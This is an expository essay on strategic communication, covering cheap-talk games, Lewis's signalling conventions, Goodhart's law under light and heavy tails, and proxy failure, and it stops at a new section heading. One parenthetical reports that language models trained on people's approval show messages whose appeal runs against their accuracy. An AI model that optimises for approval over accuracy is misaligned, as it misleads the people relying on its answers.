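# When Messages Are Optimised for the Listener's Response Instead of Accuracy

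## The sender, the listener and the rewarded response

In game theory, strategic communication is the passing of information between parties who may want different things from it. The sender knows a fact, and the listener has to act without knowing it. Often the sender gains from what the listener does, but not from the listener being right. A job applicant wants an offer, a company wants a high valuation, and someone on a dating site wants a reply. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* lists these among the cases where a speaker may want to signal "a little more" than the facts, along with chicks that exaggerate their hunger to get more food.

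The response is any effect of the message on the listener that benefits the sender, such as an action, a purchase, a vote or approval. Accuracy is how close the listener's resulting belief is to the fact. Two bodies of work are relevant to what happens to accuracy when senders pursue the response. One concerns Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its link to a goal once people use it as a target. The other is the theory of biased advice, which *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) put into its standard form.

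### The game

Chance determines the state of the world. The sender sees the state and sends a message. The listener sees only the message, forms a belief about the state and takes an action. Both then receive a payoff. In the version of this game in Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), the listener's payoff never depends directly on the message, but the sender's may, for instance if lying itself reduces it.

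Bayes' rule determines how far a message should move a listener's belief. It multiplies the prior probability of each state, which is the listener's belief before the message, by the probability that the sender would send this message in that state. It then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior, the listener's belief after the message. In an example from Zack Davis's essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, a firefly approaches a patch of forest that holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. It sees a flash. If only mates flash, the posterior probability of a mate is 1. If predators have come to imitate the flash, the products are 1/3 for a mate, 1/6 for a predator and 0 for nothing, which rescale to 2/3, 1/3 and 0. What the firefly can infer from the same flash depends on who flashes and when, so a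 listener needs some view of the sender's habits to apply Bayes' rule.

The sender's strategy is a rule for which message to send in each state, and the listener's is a rule for which action to take after each message. The two strategies are in equilibrium when neither side would do better by changing its own rule while the other's stays the same. Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT course slides *Lecture 4*, adds that after every message the sender actually uses, the listener must hold the belief that Bayes' rule yields for the sender's actual strategy. A listener in equilibrium can therefore be ignorant of the state but is never mistaken about how messages relate to it. Neither side has to work this out consciously. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, treat evolution, learning and rational choice alike as processes in which the consequences of behaviour feed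 back on the rules that produce it.

When messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff, there is always an equilibrium in which the sender's messages are unrelated to the state and the listener ignores them. Economists call this babbling, and neither side has a reason to change alone. An equilibrium in which messages reveal the state completely can exist only if no sender would gain by misrepresenting it.

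### An adviser and a client

Suppose that an adviser knows the quality of a project, q, and a client has to choose how much to invest, y. Every quality between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The right investment equals the quality, and the client loses the squared distance (y − q)², so that a miss of 0.2 costs four times as much as a miss of 0.1. After a message m, the client's expected loss splits into two parts:

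E[(y − q)² | m] = Var(q | m) + (y − E[q | m])²

The variance, Var(q | m), is the spread of quality that remains once the client knows the message. The other term is the squared gap between the investment and the true average quality behind such messages, and it is zero if the client reads the message correctly and invests that average. So a listener can lose because the message left out detail or because they misread it, and equilibrium rules out only the misreading.

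A client who learns nothing knows only that the quality lies between 0 and 1. Their best choice is to invest 0.5, and their average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, because the variance of a uniform quantity is the square of its range divided by 12. If the adviser honestly reports only which half of the range the quality lies in, the client invests 0.25 or 0.75 and the average loss falls by three quarters, to 1/48, or about 0.021.

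### How signals come to mean anything

The last calculation depends on the adviser and client both understanding the words "upper half". In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how such an understanding can arise just from a shared interest in getting things right.

Lewis's best-known case is the ride of Paul Revere, which Lepore and Stone lay out as a game in *David Lewis on Convention*. The sexton of a Boston church knows whether British troops are coming by land or by sea. Revere, who must organise the defence, sees only the lanterns in the belfry. One lantern for land and two for sea works if both men use that code, and so does the reverse. Each man gets a payoff of 1 if their codes match and 0 if they do not, and nothing about lanterns favours either code. Lewis called a regularity of this kind a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention*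 (2007) reproduces his definition, in which everyone follows the regularity, expects the others to, and prefers to follow it if the others do, although another regularity would have served if everyone had followed it instead.

Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, describes the general form of the game, which has equal numbers of states, signals and acts. Each state has one right act, and both players get a payoff of 1 for that act and 0 for any other. If each state has its own signal and each signal leads to the right act, the pair have what Lewis called a signalling system. Shuffling the signals gives another signalling system that is just as good, so with three states there are six.

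Common interest makes perfect communication possible but does not guarantee it, so a listener can end up poorly informed even if the sender did not want that. Skyrms describes an equilibrium of the three-state game in which the sender uses one signal for two of the states and never uses another. On receiving the shared signal, the listener always guesses the same state and is wrong whenever the other occurs, yet neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In his evolutionary models, almost every starting population reaches a signalling system when there are two equally likely states, but some get stuck before reaching one when there are three states, or two of unequal probability. People seem to manage quite well at this. *David Lewis in the lab*, by Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, reports laboratory experiments in which small groups quickly developed conventions of meaning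 without explicit agreement.

Lepore and Stone see a weakness in Lewis's account: nothing in the game separates a report from an instruction. A single lantern could mean that the British are coming by land, or it could be an instruction to prepare the land defences. The ambiguity is harmless while the sender and the listener want the same thing. An adviser's "the quality is 0.8" is likewise both a report and a prompt to invest 0.8. If the adviser has a reason to want large investments, the message that best serves that aim is no longer the most accurate one.

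### True messages, accurate beliefs, good actions

In everyday talk about honesty, people do not distinguish between the literal truth of a message, the accuracy of the belief it produces and the quality of the action that follows. Sobel distinguishes them by what one needs to know to judge each. To judge literal truth, one needs to know only the state and the accepted meaning of the words. A message that means "the state is one of these" is true if the actual state is among them and a lie if the sender knows that it is not. It is the whole truth if it names only the actual state. To judge accuracy, one must also know how the listener interprets the message, and to judge the action, one must know what is at stake for the listener.

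The adviser and the client show how loosely the three hang together. (The figures let claims and investments run slightly past the ends of the scale.)

| What the adviser does | What the client does | Literal truth | Client's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the exact quality | Invests the stated number | True | 0 |
| States the exact quality | Subtracts 0.1 | True | 0.010 |
| Adds 0.1 | Invests the stated number | False | 0.010 |
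| Adds 0.1 | Subtracts 0.1 | False | 0 |
| Names the correct half of the range | Invests the middle of that half | True but incomplete | 0.021 |
| Says nothing | Invests 0.5 | Neither | 0.083 |

If an adviser always adds 0.1, a trusting client has a loss of 0.01, while a client who knows the habit and subtracts 0.1 loses nothing. Sobel's examples are sellers' inflated claims and overgenerous letters of recommendation, which are false but harmless as long as readers discount them fully. A client who wrongly subtracts 0.1 from an exact adviser's report also has a loss of 0.01. The exaggerator's trusting client is still far better off than a client with no adviser. A constant exaggeration would have to reach about 0.29, the square root of 1/12, before trusting it was as bad as having no adviser.

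A true statement can also do more damage than a false one. If the quality is exactly 0.5 and the adviser says it is "at least 0.5", a client who takes this at face value considers every quality from 0.5 to 1 equally likely, invests 0.75 and loses 0.0625. If the adviser had falsely said 0.6, the same client would have lost 0.01. A client who had heard nothing would have invested 0.5 and lost nothing, but only by luck, since they would have had just the prior to go on. It therefore makes sense to compare averages over all possible qualities rather than single cases.

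In this example, the accuracy of the client's best estimate and the quality of the investment rise and fall together because the client invests the estimate. In other cases they may not. A reader's comment under *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* describes a seeker looking for an object that is equally likely to lie north, east, south or west. Two thirds of the witnesses want to help, one third want to hinder, and everybody knows these proportions. The object is in the north, but a hostile witness says "south". By Bayes' rule, the seeker now gives south a probability of 2/3 and north 1/3, up from 1/4, and so walks in exactly the wrong direction. The message would still count as an improvement under any measure of accuracy based only on the probability of the true state.

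### When does pursuing the response lower accuracy?

To measure the effect of rewarding the listener's response, we compare the messages a sender would choose if rewarded for that response with those the same sender would choose if rewarded for the accuracy of the listener's belief. The sender's knowledge stays the same in both cases. We can also keep the listener's way of reading messages the same, or let it adjust until sender and listener are in equilibrium. For the adviser and the client, the damage from rewarding the response is the increase in the average squared error of the client's estimate.

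The effect of selecting messages for the listener's response depends on how that response relates to accuracy. If the adviser's reward is highest when the client invests exactly q, selecting for the response is the same as selecting for accuracy, so the comparison shows no difference. Wolitzky notes that full revelation is an equilibrium whenever sender and listener rank the possible actions the same way in every state, even if they do not care equally about the outcome. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both the same payoffs as babbling.

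Most relationships lie somewhere in between, and Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) studied that range in *Communication and Common Interest*. They generated games with three equally likely states and three possible acts, and drew each player's payoffs at random from 0 to 99. They scored the common interest in a game by how often the two players ranked pairs of acts in the same order, and took 1,500 games at each level of the score. Then they searched every game for an equilibrium in which the listener's acts vary with the state. The share of games with at least one such equilibrium rose steadily with common interest, but a few had one even though the players' rankings were exactly reversed in every state. In an example they built on that pattern, the listener's acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58. In one state of that game, the players share a second-best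 act that is nearly as good for each as the best, so their conflict is less complete than the rankings suggest. The equilibrium is also fragile, since the listener could stop using the information without lowering its payoff. The study counts games in which informative communication is possible, which gives little indication of how often players would reach it.

Whether the listener knows what the sender wants matters as much. An adviser who earns a commission on every unit invested, whatever the quality, will claim the maximum quality of 1 every time if the client believes every word. The client then always invests 1 and loses 1/3 on average, four times the loss from hearing nothing. In the formula above, 1/12 of that loss comes from missing detail and 1/4 from misreading. A client who knows about the commission disregards the claim and invests 0.5. This avoids the loss from misreading,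 but the client still learns nothing about the project's quality and loses 1/12 on average. Many listeners are in neither position and know only the odds, like the seeker, who knew exactly what share of the witnesses were hostile and still went south.

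## Why selecting messages for their effect weakens their link to the truth

A sender usually has several messages to choose from. A newspaper can put any of a dozen headlines on the same story, and an adviser can describe the same project in many ways. If the sender keeps the version that gets the strongest response, the response becomes a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of the real goal, which here is accuracy.

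Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes his original remark that an observed regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Neither version specifies how much of the link between a measure and what it measures disappears, or under what conditions, but a small model helps with both questions.

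### Accuracy plus everything else

Let G be the accuracy of the belief a message produces, and let X be everything else about the message that moves the listener, such as charm, flattery or alarm. The response is the sum of the two:

M = G + X

The listener's habits stay fixed, so each candidate message has one value of G and one of X. Zero is the average candidate, and one unit is one standard deviation of accuracy, the usual measure of spread.

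Suppose that accuracy (G) and appeal (X) are independent and each follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a sender picks the most accurate of 100 candidate messages, its G is about 2.51 on average. If the sender instead picks the one with the strongest response (M, the sum of G and X), its M is about 3.55 on average. Accuracy and appeal contribute equally to that total on average, so the chosen message's accuracy is about 1.77. A message picked at random has an average accuracy of 0, so choosing by response still gives the listener 71% of the gain from choosing by accuracy. But anyone who takes the response as a measure of the chosen message's accuracy overestimates that accuracy by a factor of two on average.

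The loss is larger when appeal varies more. If X has a standard deviation of s, the winner's expected accuracy is 2.51/√(1 + s²), which is 0.79 when s = 3.

Strong selection also makes the response less useful for judging which messages are more accurate. Across all candidates in the first example, the correlation between M and G is 0.71. It falls to about 0.38 among the 10% with the strongest responses and about 0.30 among the top 1%, because the top messages get similar responses but still vary widely in accuracy.

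### When a few messages have enormous appeal

Very large values are so rare under a bell curve that a very large sum nearly always comes from two fairly large parts. In the example above, a response of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from G = 5 and X = 5 as from G = 0 and X = 10.

If appeal instead has a heavy tail, extreme values are much more common. Under a power law whose density falls as x^(−3.5), an appeal of 10 is only about 11 times rarer than an appeal of 5, while an accuracy of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than an accuracy of 0. A message with an appeal of 10 and an ordinary accuracy of 0 is therefore more than 20,000 times as likely as one with 5 on both. As the sender selects more strongly, the chosen messages' high scores come increasingly from appeal.

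The effect is easiest to see when every message is either worthless (G = 0) or perfectly accurate (G = 1). The table shows how many times more likely an accurate message is than a worthless one to get a response of a given size.

| Distribution of appeal | Response of 2 | Response of 5 | Response of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 4.5 | 90 | 13,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
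| Power law, exponent 3.5 | 11 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

If appeal is normally distributed, the stronger the response, the better evidence it is of accuracy. If appeal is exponentially distributed, the evidence stops improving. If appeal follows a power law, a moderate response is good evidence of accuracy, but an enormous one is almost no evidence.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved theorems about this dependence on tails. They keep only the fraction α of candidates with the highest M and study ρ_α, the correlation between M and G within that fraction, as α shrinks towards zero. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation goes to about zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong if it becomes negative, so that further selection does harm. All but the last of their theorems assume that G and X are independent. They write ε for the ratio of X's standard deviation to G's.

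If both are normal, the correlation tends to zero very slowly:

ρ_α ~ 1 / (ε √(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π))

The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as α goes to zero.

If G is uniform between 0 and 1 and X is exponential with mean 1/λ, the correlation is exactly zero once α is at or below (1 − e^(−λ))/λ. Lowering α further doesn't change the average accuracy of the selected messages. With an average appeal of 0.1, for example, keeping the top 10% raises average accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9, and keeping a smaller share doesn't raise it further.

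The strong form appears if G is uniform and X follows a power law with density proportional to x^(−β), where β is above 3 and, for technical reasons, not equal to 4. For small α the correlation is then negative, and its size is proportional to α^(1/(β−1))/ε. The reason lies in a property of power laws. A message of accuracy g needs an appeal of at least m − g to reach a high bar m, and power-law values that clear a bar tend to clear it by a margin proportional to the bar:

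E[M | M ≥ m, G = g] = m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

Less accurate messages need more appeal to be selected, so they exceed the selection threshold by more. If α and ε shrink at about the same rate, the correlation among the selected messages can fall as low as −1/2 when β is near 4.

As selection tightens, average accuracy first rises, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been if the message had been picked at random. Very tight selection is therefore "harmful" only in the sense that it loses the earlier gains.

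If G also follows a power law, with an exponent γ that is also above 3, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If γ is smaller than β, accuracy has the heavier tail, so the correlation among top messages tends to 1 and the response becomes an excellent guide to accuracy. If γ is larger, the correlation becomes negative, though this may take extreme selection. In one computed example, with γ = 7, β = 3.5 and ε = 1/256, the harm began only at about the top one in four million messages.

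For messages, the favourable case seems the less likely one. Accuracy has a ceiling, because no belief can be more accurate than exactly right, while the reach of a rumour or a joke has no obvious limit.

The last theorem drops the assumption that appeal is independent of accuracy. Appeal still has the same variance and an average of zero at every level of accuracy, but its tail is heavier for less accurate messages. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case of this kind in which the average of G among the selected messages falls without limit as selection tightens. For example, wild rumours might mostly fall flat but occasionally spread everywhere. On average they would have no more appeal than sober reports, but they would dominate the very top of the list.

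A high correlation between effect and accuracy across ordinary messages is a poor guide to how far a sender can safely select for effect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose user gradually acquires a taste for whatever the system shows. They scored 100,000 versions of the system with a measure that underestimated this change in taste. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction, but the version that scored highest gave a satisfaction of 986, while the best version gave 56,539. They present this as an illustration, not as evidence about real systems.

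Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, so developers need a principled limit on optimisation. The breaking point is indeed hard to locate, because it depends on the most extreme cases, which have the least data. But the paper also treats the strong form as the plausible default, which the theorems do not establish. The theorems show what follows from each kind of tail, and only observation can show which kind a particular set of messages has.

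### When appeal works against accuracy

In the cases so far, a message's appeal has mostly been unrelated to its accuracy, but often making a message more accurate makes it less appealing. If a medical trial had a small sample and found a modest effect, a careful account has to mention both, and each makes the account duller.

Suppose that both are normal again, that X has a standard deviation of 2, and that its correlation with G is −0.6. Whether selection helps depends on the covariance of accuracy with the response, which is positive if the two tend to rise together:

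Cov(G, M) = Var(G) + Cov(G, X) = 1 + (−0.6 × 1 × 2) = −0.2

The covariance is negative, so messages with stronger responses are on average less accurate. The best of 100 by response has an expected accuracy of about −0.31, worse than a message picked at random, and a larger choice makes it worse still. (A covariance of this kind also turns up in work on language models trained on people's approval.)

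For any normal G and X, the winning message's expected accuracy is Cov(G, M) divided by the standard deviation of M, multiplied by the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidate messages. The figures below come from this formula.

| How the sender chooses | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By accuracy | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| By response: X independent, standard deviation 1 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
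| By response: standard deviation 2, correlation −0.4 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| By response: standard deviation 2, correlation −0.6 | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.40 |

Selecting for the response therefore reduces accuracy only if appeal varies more than accuracy does and the negative correlation between them is strong enough. When appeal has a standard deviation of 2, for example, the correlation must be below −0.5. At −0.4, selection still improves accuracy slightly.

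Majka and El-Mhamdi studied this kind of dependence formally. They sort outcomes mainly by what happens to the average of G among messages with M above a bar m, as the bar rises:

- There is no Goodhart effect if the correlation between M and G stays positive and the average of G approaches its highest possible value.
- The effect is benign if the correlation goes to zero but the average of G still approaches its highest possible value.
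- It is weak if the average of G stays below some level short of the maximum.
- It is strong if the average of G approaches its lowest possible value.

So "strong" now means something more drastic than it did in 2024. The power-law example in which accuracy falls back to its starting average was strong under the earlier definition but is only weak under the new one.

Their first result concerns normal variables with mean zero. Write a for the variance of G, b for that of X and c for their covariance. If a is greater than b, then as m grows:

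E[G | M > m] ~ m (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Corr(G, M | M > m) ~ (a + c) √(a + b + 2c) / (m √(ab − c²))

The correlation among top messages falls toward zero, but this is benign because average accuracy still grows without limit. A sender who looked only at the correlation would wrongly conclude that selection had stopped working.

The condition that a is greater than b guarantees that a + c is positive. The example with two independent standard normals doesn't meet this condition, because a equals b, but its covariance c is zero, so a + c is 1 and accuracy still rises. The benign result doesn't apply to the opposed example, where a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.2. There a + c is −0.2, so average accuracy falls without limit as the bar rises.

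For heavy tails they give one worked example of the strong effect. G is exponential with mean 1, and X follows a power law with minimum value η and exponent b (no longer a variance). The two are linked so that a large X tends to go with a small G. As the bar m rises, the average accuracy of messages above it shrinks like (η/m)^(b−1) towards zero, its lowest possible value. With η = 1 and m = 100, this is about one part in 10,000 for b = 3 and one part in a million for b = 4.

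The heavier tail is therefore less harmful in this example, the opposite of what the independent cases would suggest. A lighter tail makes any given large appeal more exceptional, and here exceptional appeal goes with exceptionally low accuracy. How X depends on G can matter as much as how heavy its tail is.

### Four ways to lose the link

In all these examples, the sender only picks from a fixed pool of candidate messages. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a wider range of failures and divides them into four kinds.

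Regressional Goodhart is the statistical effect in which selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for whatever makes the proxy differ from the goal. An editor who runs the most widely shared of 100 reports about a storm will probably get one that is better than average, but some of its popularity will be due to a good photograph. The examples with independent G and X all show regressional Goodhart.

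Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. For example, eyewitnesses who remember more details may usually be more reliable, but the most detailed account may come from someone whose imagination fills the gaps in their memory.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not help achieve the goal. For example, people who know a subject well tend to talk about it confidently, so confidence is a fair sign of knowledge. But a speaking coach can make a client sound more confident without teaching them anything about the subject.

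Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals that learns which proxy others rely on and exploits it. For example, some predators imitate the flash of a firefly's mate.

The causal and adversarial kinds change the pool being selected from. After enough coaching, confident speakers know no more than hesitant ones, so a listener who picks a confident speaker at random does worse than before. Past correlations then predict the future poorly, even for a sender or listener who selects only weakly.

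### Proxy failure and the treadmill

In 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi paid a reward for every dead rat, and later for every rat's tail. Residents brought in thousands. Soon tailless rats were running around the city, and some people had started breeding rats to collect the bounty. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats and the population surged. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) uses the episode to introduce a general account of what it calls proxy failure.

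In their account, a regulator pursues a goal by giving feedback to agents, which need not be people or be aware of anything. The proxy is some output of the agents that the regulator uses to decide what feedback each agent gets. In Hanoi, the government was the regulator, fewer rats were the goal, the residents were the agents and the tails were the proxy. A listener also fits the role of regulator, with an accurate belief as the goal, senders as the agents and whatever makes a message convincing as the proxy.

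Regulators rely on proxies because they often cannot observe the goal directly or foresee every consequence of an action, yet still have to rank their options. Listeners are in the same position, since a listener who could observe a message's accuracy would not need the message.

Pressure towards failure arises when the feedback has consequences for the agents and they can produce the proxy in many ways that are partly independent of the goal. Agents then search for the most efficient way of producing the proxy, which often takes less effort than serving the goal as well. John and colleagues suggest that the more complex a system is, the less likely it is that the best way to produce the proxy is also the best way to achieve the goal, though they say this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing.

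Other forces can hold this pressure in check. A company whose internal targets drift too far from profitability may go bankrupt, so competition limits how bad its targets can get. In economic models of incentives, the usual advice is that an employer should reward a measure less strongly if it can be distorted, and a listener might likewise commit to responding less strongly to messages.

When agents find an easier way to produce the proxy, the regulator may respond by demanding more of it or adding a new requirement, and the agents adapt again. John and colleagues call this cycle the proxy treadmill, a term from earlier work by McCoy and Haig. The treadmill makes signals unstable and more elaborate, and increases their quantity.

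In primate pregnancy, for example, mothers' bodies used a hormone as a sign that an early embryo was viable, and embryos evolved a mimic of it. Embryos now produce huge amounts of the mimic and mothers' bodies require them, apparently because each side repeatedly adapted to the other. Grade inflation at universities is similar, and it is hard for one university to stop alone. When Princeton tried to curb its grades, no other university followed, students ranked it lower, and it gave up.

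Two published commentaries dispute how the account treats animal signals. John and colleagues had argued that peahens might go on preferring large tails even if these no longer indicated a healthy mate. One commentary denies that the peacock's tail is a failed proxy, because a peahen's real goal is to have many grandchildren. A healthy but drab son who attracts no mates gives her none, so a large tail predicts what matters. The commentary makes a similar objection to their example of newborn marsupials, which grow strong forearms to win the race to their mother's teats, to the detriment of the rest of their bodies. A newborn that won the race but died before breeding would leave no descendants, so evolution should produce a balance that suits both mother and offspring.

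John and colleagues accept the first objection as a valid view of the case, but reply that a proxy fails or succeeds only relative to a chosen regulator and goal. What helps each peacock win mates may still leave the population worse off than one that devotes less to display, and strong forearms may have kept marsupials from evolving into something like whales or bats. This defence is reasonable, but if one can always find some goal that the proxy serves, calling something a proxy failure explains little until one says whose goal is meant. The goal is easier to choose for messages, because the listener wants to know the facts and accuracy is a goal separate from the response.

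The same commentary includes an example that is harder for the account to explain. Many harmless animals imitate the bright colours of poisonous ones, but predators still avoid those colours. One mistaken attack on a poisonous animal harms a predator far more than many missed meals do. A signal can therefore last despite many dishonest senders, as long as ignoring it is harmful enough.

The other commentary concerns costly signals, whose production cost is supposed to limit exaggeration. According to earlier models, these signals can remain reliable indefinitely, which is hard to reconcile with a treadmill. Harris (2024), in *The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals*, traces the disagreement to assumptions about speed. Costly signals can be stable in the earlier models because these assume that the cost of producing a bit more of the signal is fixed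 and that receivers quickly stop preferring an inflated signal. If instead the cost falls faster than the use of the signal grows, even costly signals eventually inflate, unless something else slows their growth. Inflated signals last longer if receivers are slow to change their preferences. A handwritten letter, for example, shows that the writer made an effort only while there is no easy way to produce one.

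John and colleagues welcomed this analysis as worth developing. It bears on their own doubt about whether equilibrium models are the right tool for studying proxy failure. Such models describe the situation after both sides have finished adjusting, but on a treadmill one side may always lag behind the other.

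## How much a biased sender can convey when talk is free

An adviser on commission wants the largest possible investment whatever the quality of the project, so a client who knows about the commission learns nothing from the advice. Most advisers want the client to invest somewhat more than is wise, but not to invest in a worthless project. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much such an adviser can convey through cheap talk, which means messages that are free to send, bind no one and cannot be checked.

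As before, every quality q between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and a client who invests y loses (y − q)². The adviser now loses (y − q − b)², where b is the adviser's bias, so the adviser's ideal investment is always b above the quality. Both sides know b. Each has already adjusted to the other's behaviour, whereas on the proxy treadmill one side might lag behind.

### Why exact reports fail

Suppose that b is 0.04, that the adviser always states the exact quality, and that the client believes it. An adviser who sees a quality of 0.60 wants an investment of 0.64, and can get it by saying "0.64". Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium. If the client notices and subtracts 0.04 from every claim, the adviser can say "0.68". The same problem arises in any code that gives each quality its own message, because the adviser always does better by sending the message for a quality that is higher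 by b.

A biased adviser can still be honest if they cannot exaggerate by just a little. In an example from Wolitzky, the only possible qualities are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so the smallest exaggeration raises the investment by 1/4. If the bias is 3/16 and the quality is 0, reporting 1/4 leads to an investment 1/16 above the adviser's ideal, while the truth leads to one 3/16 below it, so the adviser lies. If the bias is below 1/8, the smallest exaggeration would overshoot the ideal by more than the truth falls short of it, so the adviser reports honestly.

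### Intervals that grow by 4b

When quality varies continuously, the adviser and the client can create such gaps themselves by using only a few messages. Suppose the adviser says "low" for qualities below some boundary t and "high" for qualities above it. The client then invests the midpoint of whichever interval the adviser names.

An adviser who sees a quality of exactly t must be indifferent between the two messages. If they preferred "high", an adviser who saw a slightly lower quality would prefer it too, and t would not be the boundary. Their ideal investment, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two investments. The lower investment is half the length of the lower interval below t, and the upper one is half the length of the upper interval above t. Equal distances from t + b require:

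(upper length)/2 − b = (lower length)/2 + b

The upper interval is 4b longer than the lower one. With b = 0.04, the boundary is at 0.42 and the intervals have lengths 0.42 and 0.58.

The same condition holds at every boundary if there are more messages, so each interval is 4b longer than the one before. If the first of N intervals has length ℓ, the lengths add up to 1 when:

Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

The first interval must have a positive length, so 2bN(N − 1) has to be less than 1. The largest number of intervals that meets this condition is:

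N = ⌈−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For b = 0.04 the expression inside them is about 3.07, so the adviser can use four messages.

| Quality | Length of interval | Client invests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.095 |
| 0.18 to 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.345 |
| 0.51 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.755 |

At the boundary of 0.18, for example, the adviser's ideal is 0.22, which is exactly halfway between 0.095 and 0.345.

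The adviser conveys bad news more precisely than good news. He has no reason to make a project sound worse than it is, so the client can believe a low report. A report of "high", however, has to cover almost half of all projects. The client's average loss is the sum of the cubed interval lengths divided by 12, or about 0.0132, compared with 0.083 for a client who hears nothing. About three quarters of the 0.0132 comes from the top interval.

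Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium divides the range into intervals in this way, and their proof covers many other kinds of loss and distributions of quality. Wolitzky shows why the number of intervals is always limited. For any two investments the adviser can bring about, there is a quality at which the adviser is indifferent between them, so the adviser's ideal at that quality lies between the two. The client's ideal at that quality also lies between them, because the client makes the lower investment only for lower qualities and the higher one only for higher qualities. Since the two ideals are a fixed distance apart, the investments must be at least that far apart, and only a limited number of them fit between 0 and 1.

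### The adviser loses too

In equilibrium the client invests the right amount on average, so on average the adviser doesn't get the extra investment they want. The client's imprecision also hurts the adviser, whose average loss is therefore the client's average loss plus b².

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Client's average loss | Adviser's average loss | b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
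| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.1458 | 0.0625 |

The last column gives the adviser's loss if the client could see the project's quality directly. With a bias of 0.04, not being believed makes the adviser's loss about nine times as large. The adviser would benefit from committing to exact reports before seeing the project, but cheap talk provides no way to do so. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the adviser cannot convey anything.

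The last column also gives the client's loss from believing an adviser who openly adds b to every quality. In every row this is less than the client loses in equilibrium. So when both sides understand each other's incentives, the client loses more through vagueness than a trusting client would lose through exaggeration. But the trusting arrangement lasts only as long as the client fails to discount the claims and the adviser doesn't use that trust to exaggerate more for some other purpose.

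### Several equilibria

With these losses, there is exactly one equilibrium for each number of intervals from one up to the maximum given by the formula. (The original proof that an equilibrium exists for every smaller number contained an error, which Kandori and Kono corrected in 2019.) With b = 0.04 there are four equilibria. The client's average loss is 0.0833 with one interval (the babbling equilibrium), 0.0224 with two, 0.0135 with three and 0.0132 with four.

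Before the adviser sees the project, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. After seeing it, the adviser may prefer one with fewer. For example, an adviser who sees a quality of 0.46 wants an investment of 0.50. Babbling would produce exactly that investment, while the four-interval equilibrium produces only 0.345.

Economists often rule out implausible equilibria by asking how a listener would react to an unexpected message. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) explain in their survey that this doesn't work when talk is free, because a babbling adviser can choose at random among all the possible messages, so no message is unexpected.

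Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed a different test in 2008. An equilibrium passes if an adviser with the worst possible project would not want to confess, even if the client would believe the confession. The client has good reason to believe it, since an adviser who wants larger investments gains nothing by pretending that a project is worthless. With b = 0.04, this adviser wants an investment of 0.04, and a confession would bring 0. The three-interval equilibrium brings about 0.087, which is further from 0.04 than 0 is, so the adviser would confess. The same is true with two intervals or one. With four intervals the adviser gets 0.005 and prefers not to confess, so only the most informative equilibrium passes.

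Other tests give different results. Joseph Farrell's test rejects an equilibrium if some group of senders could make a new statement that the listener should believe because only that group would want to make it. In Crawford and Sobel's game, this test rejects every equilibrium whenever an informative one exists. The theory therefore sets a firm upper limit on what the adviser can convey, but gives weaker grounds for expecting people to reach that limit.

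### Two projects, or an unreliable pigeon

The limit applies when a sender sends one message about one quantity through a channel that always works. Changing any of these conditions can let more information through.

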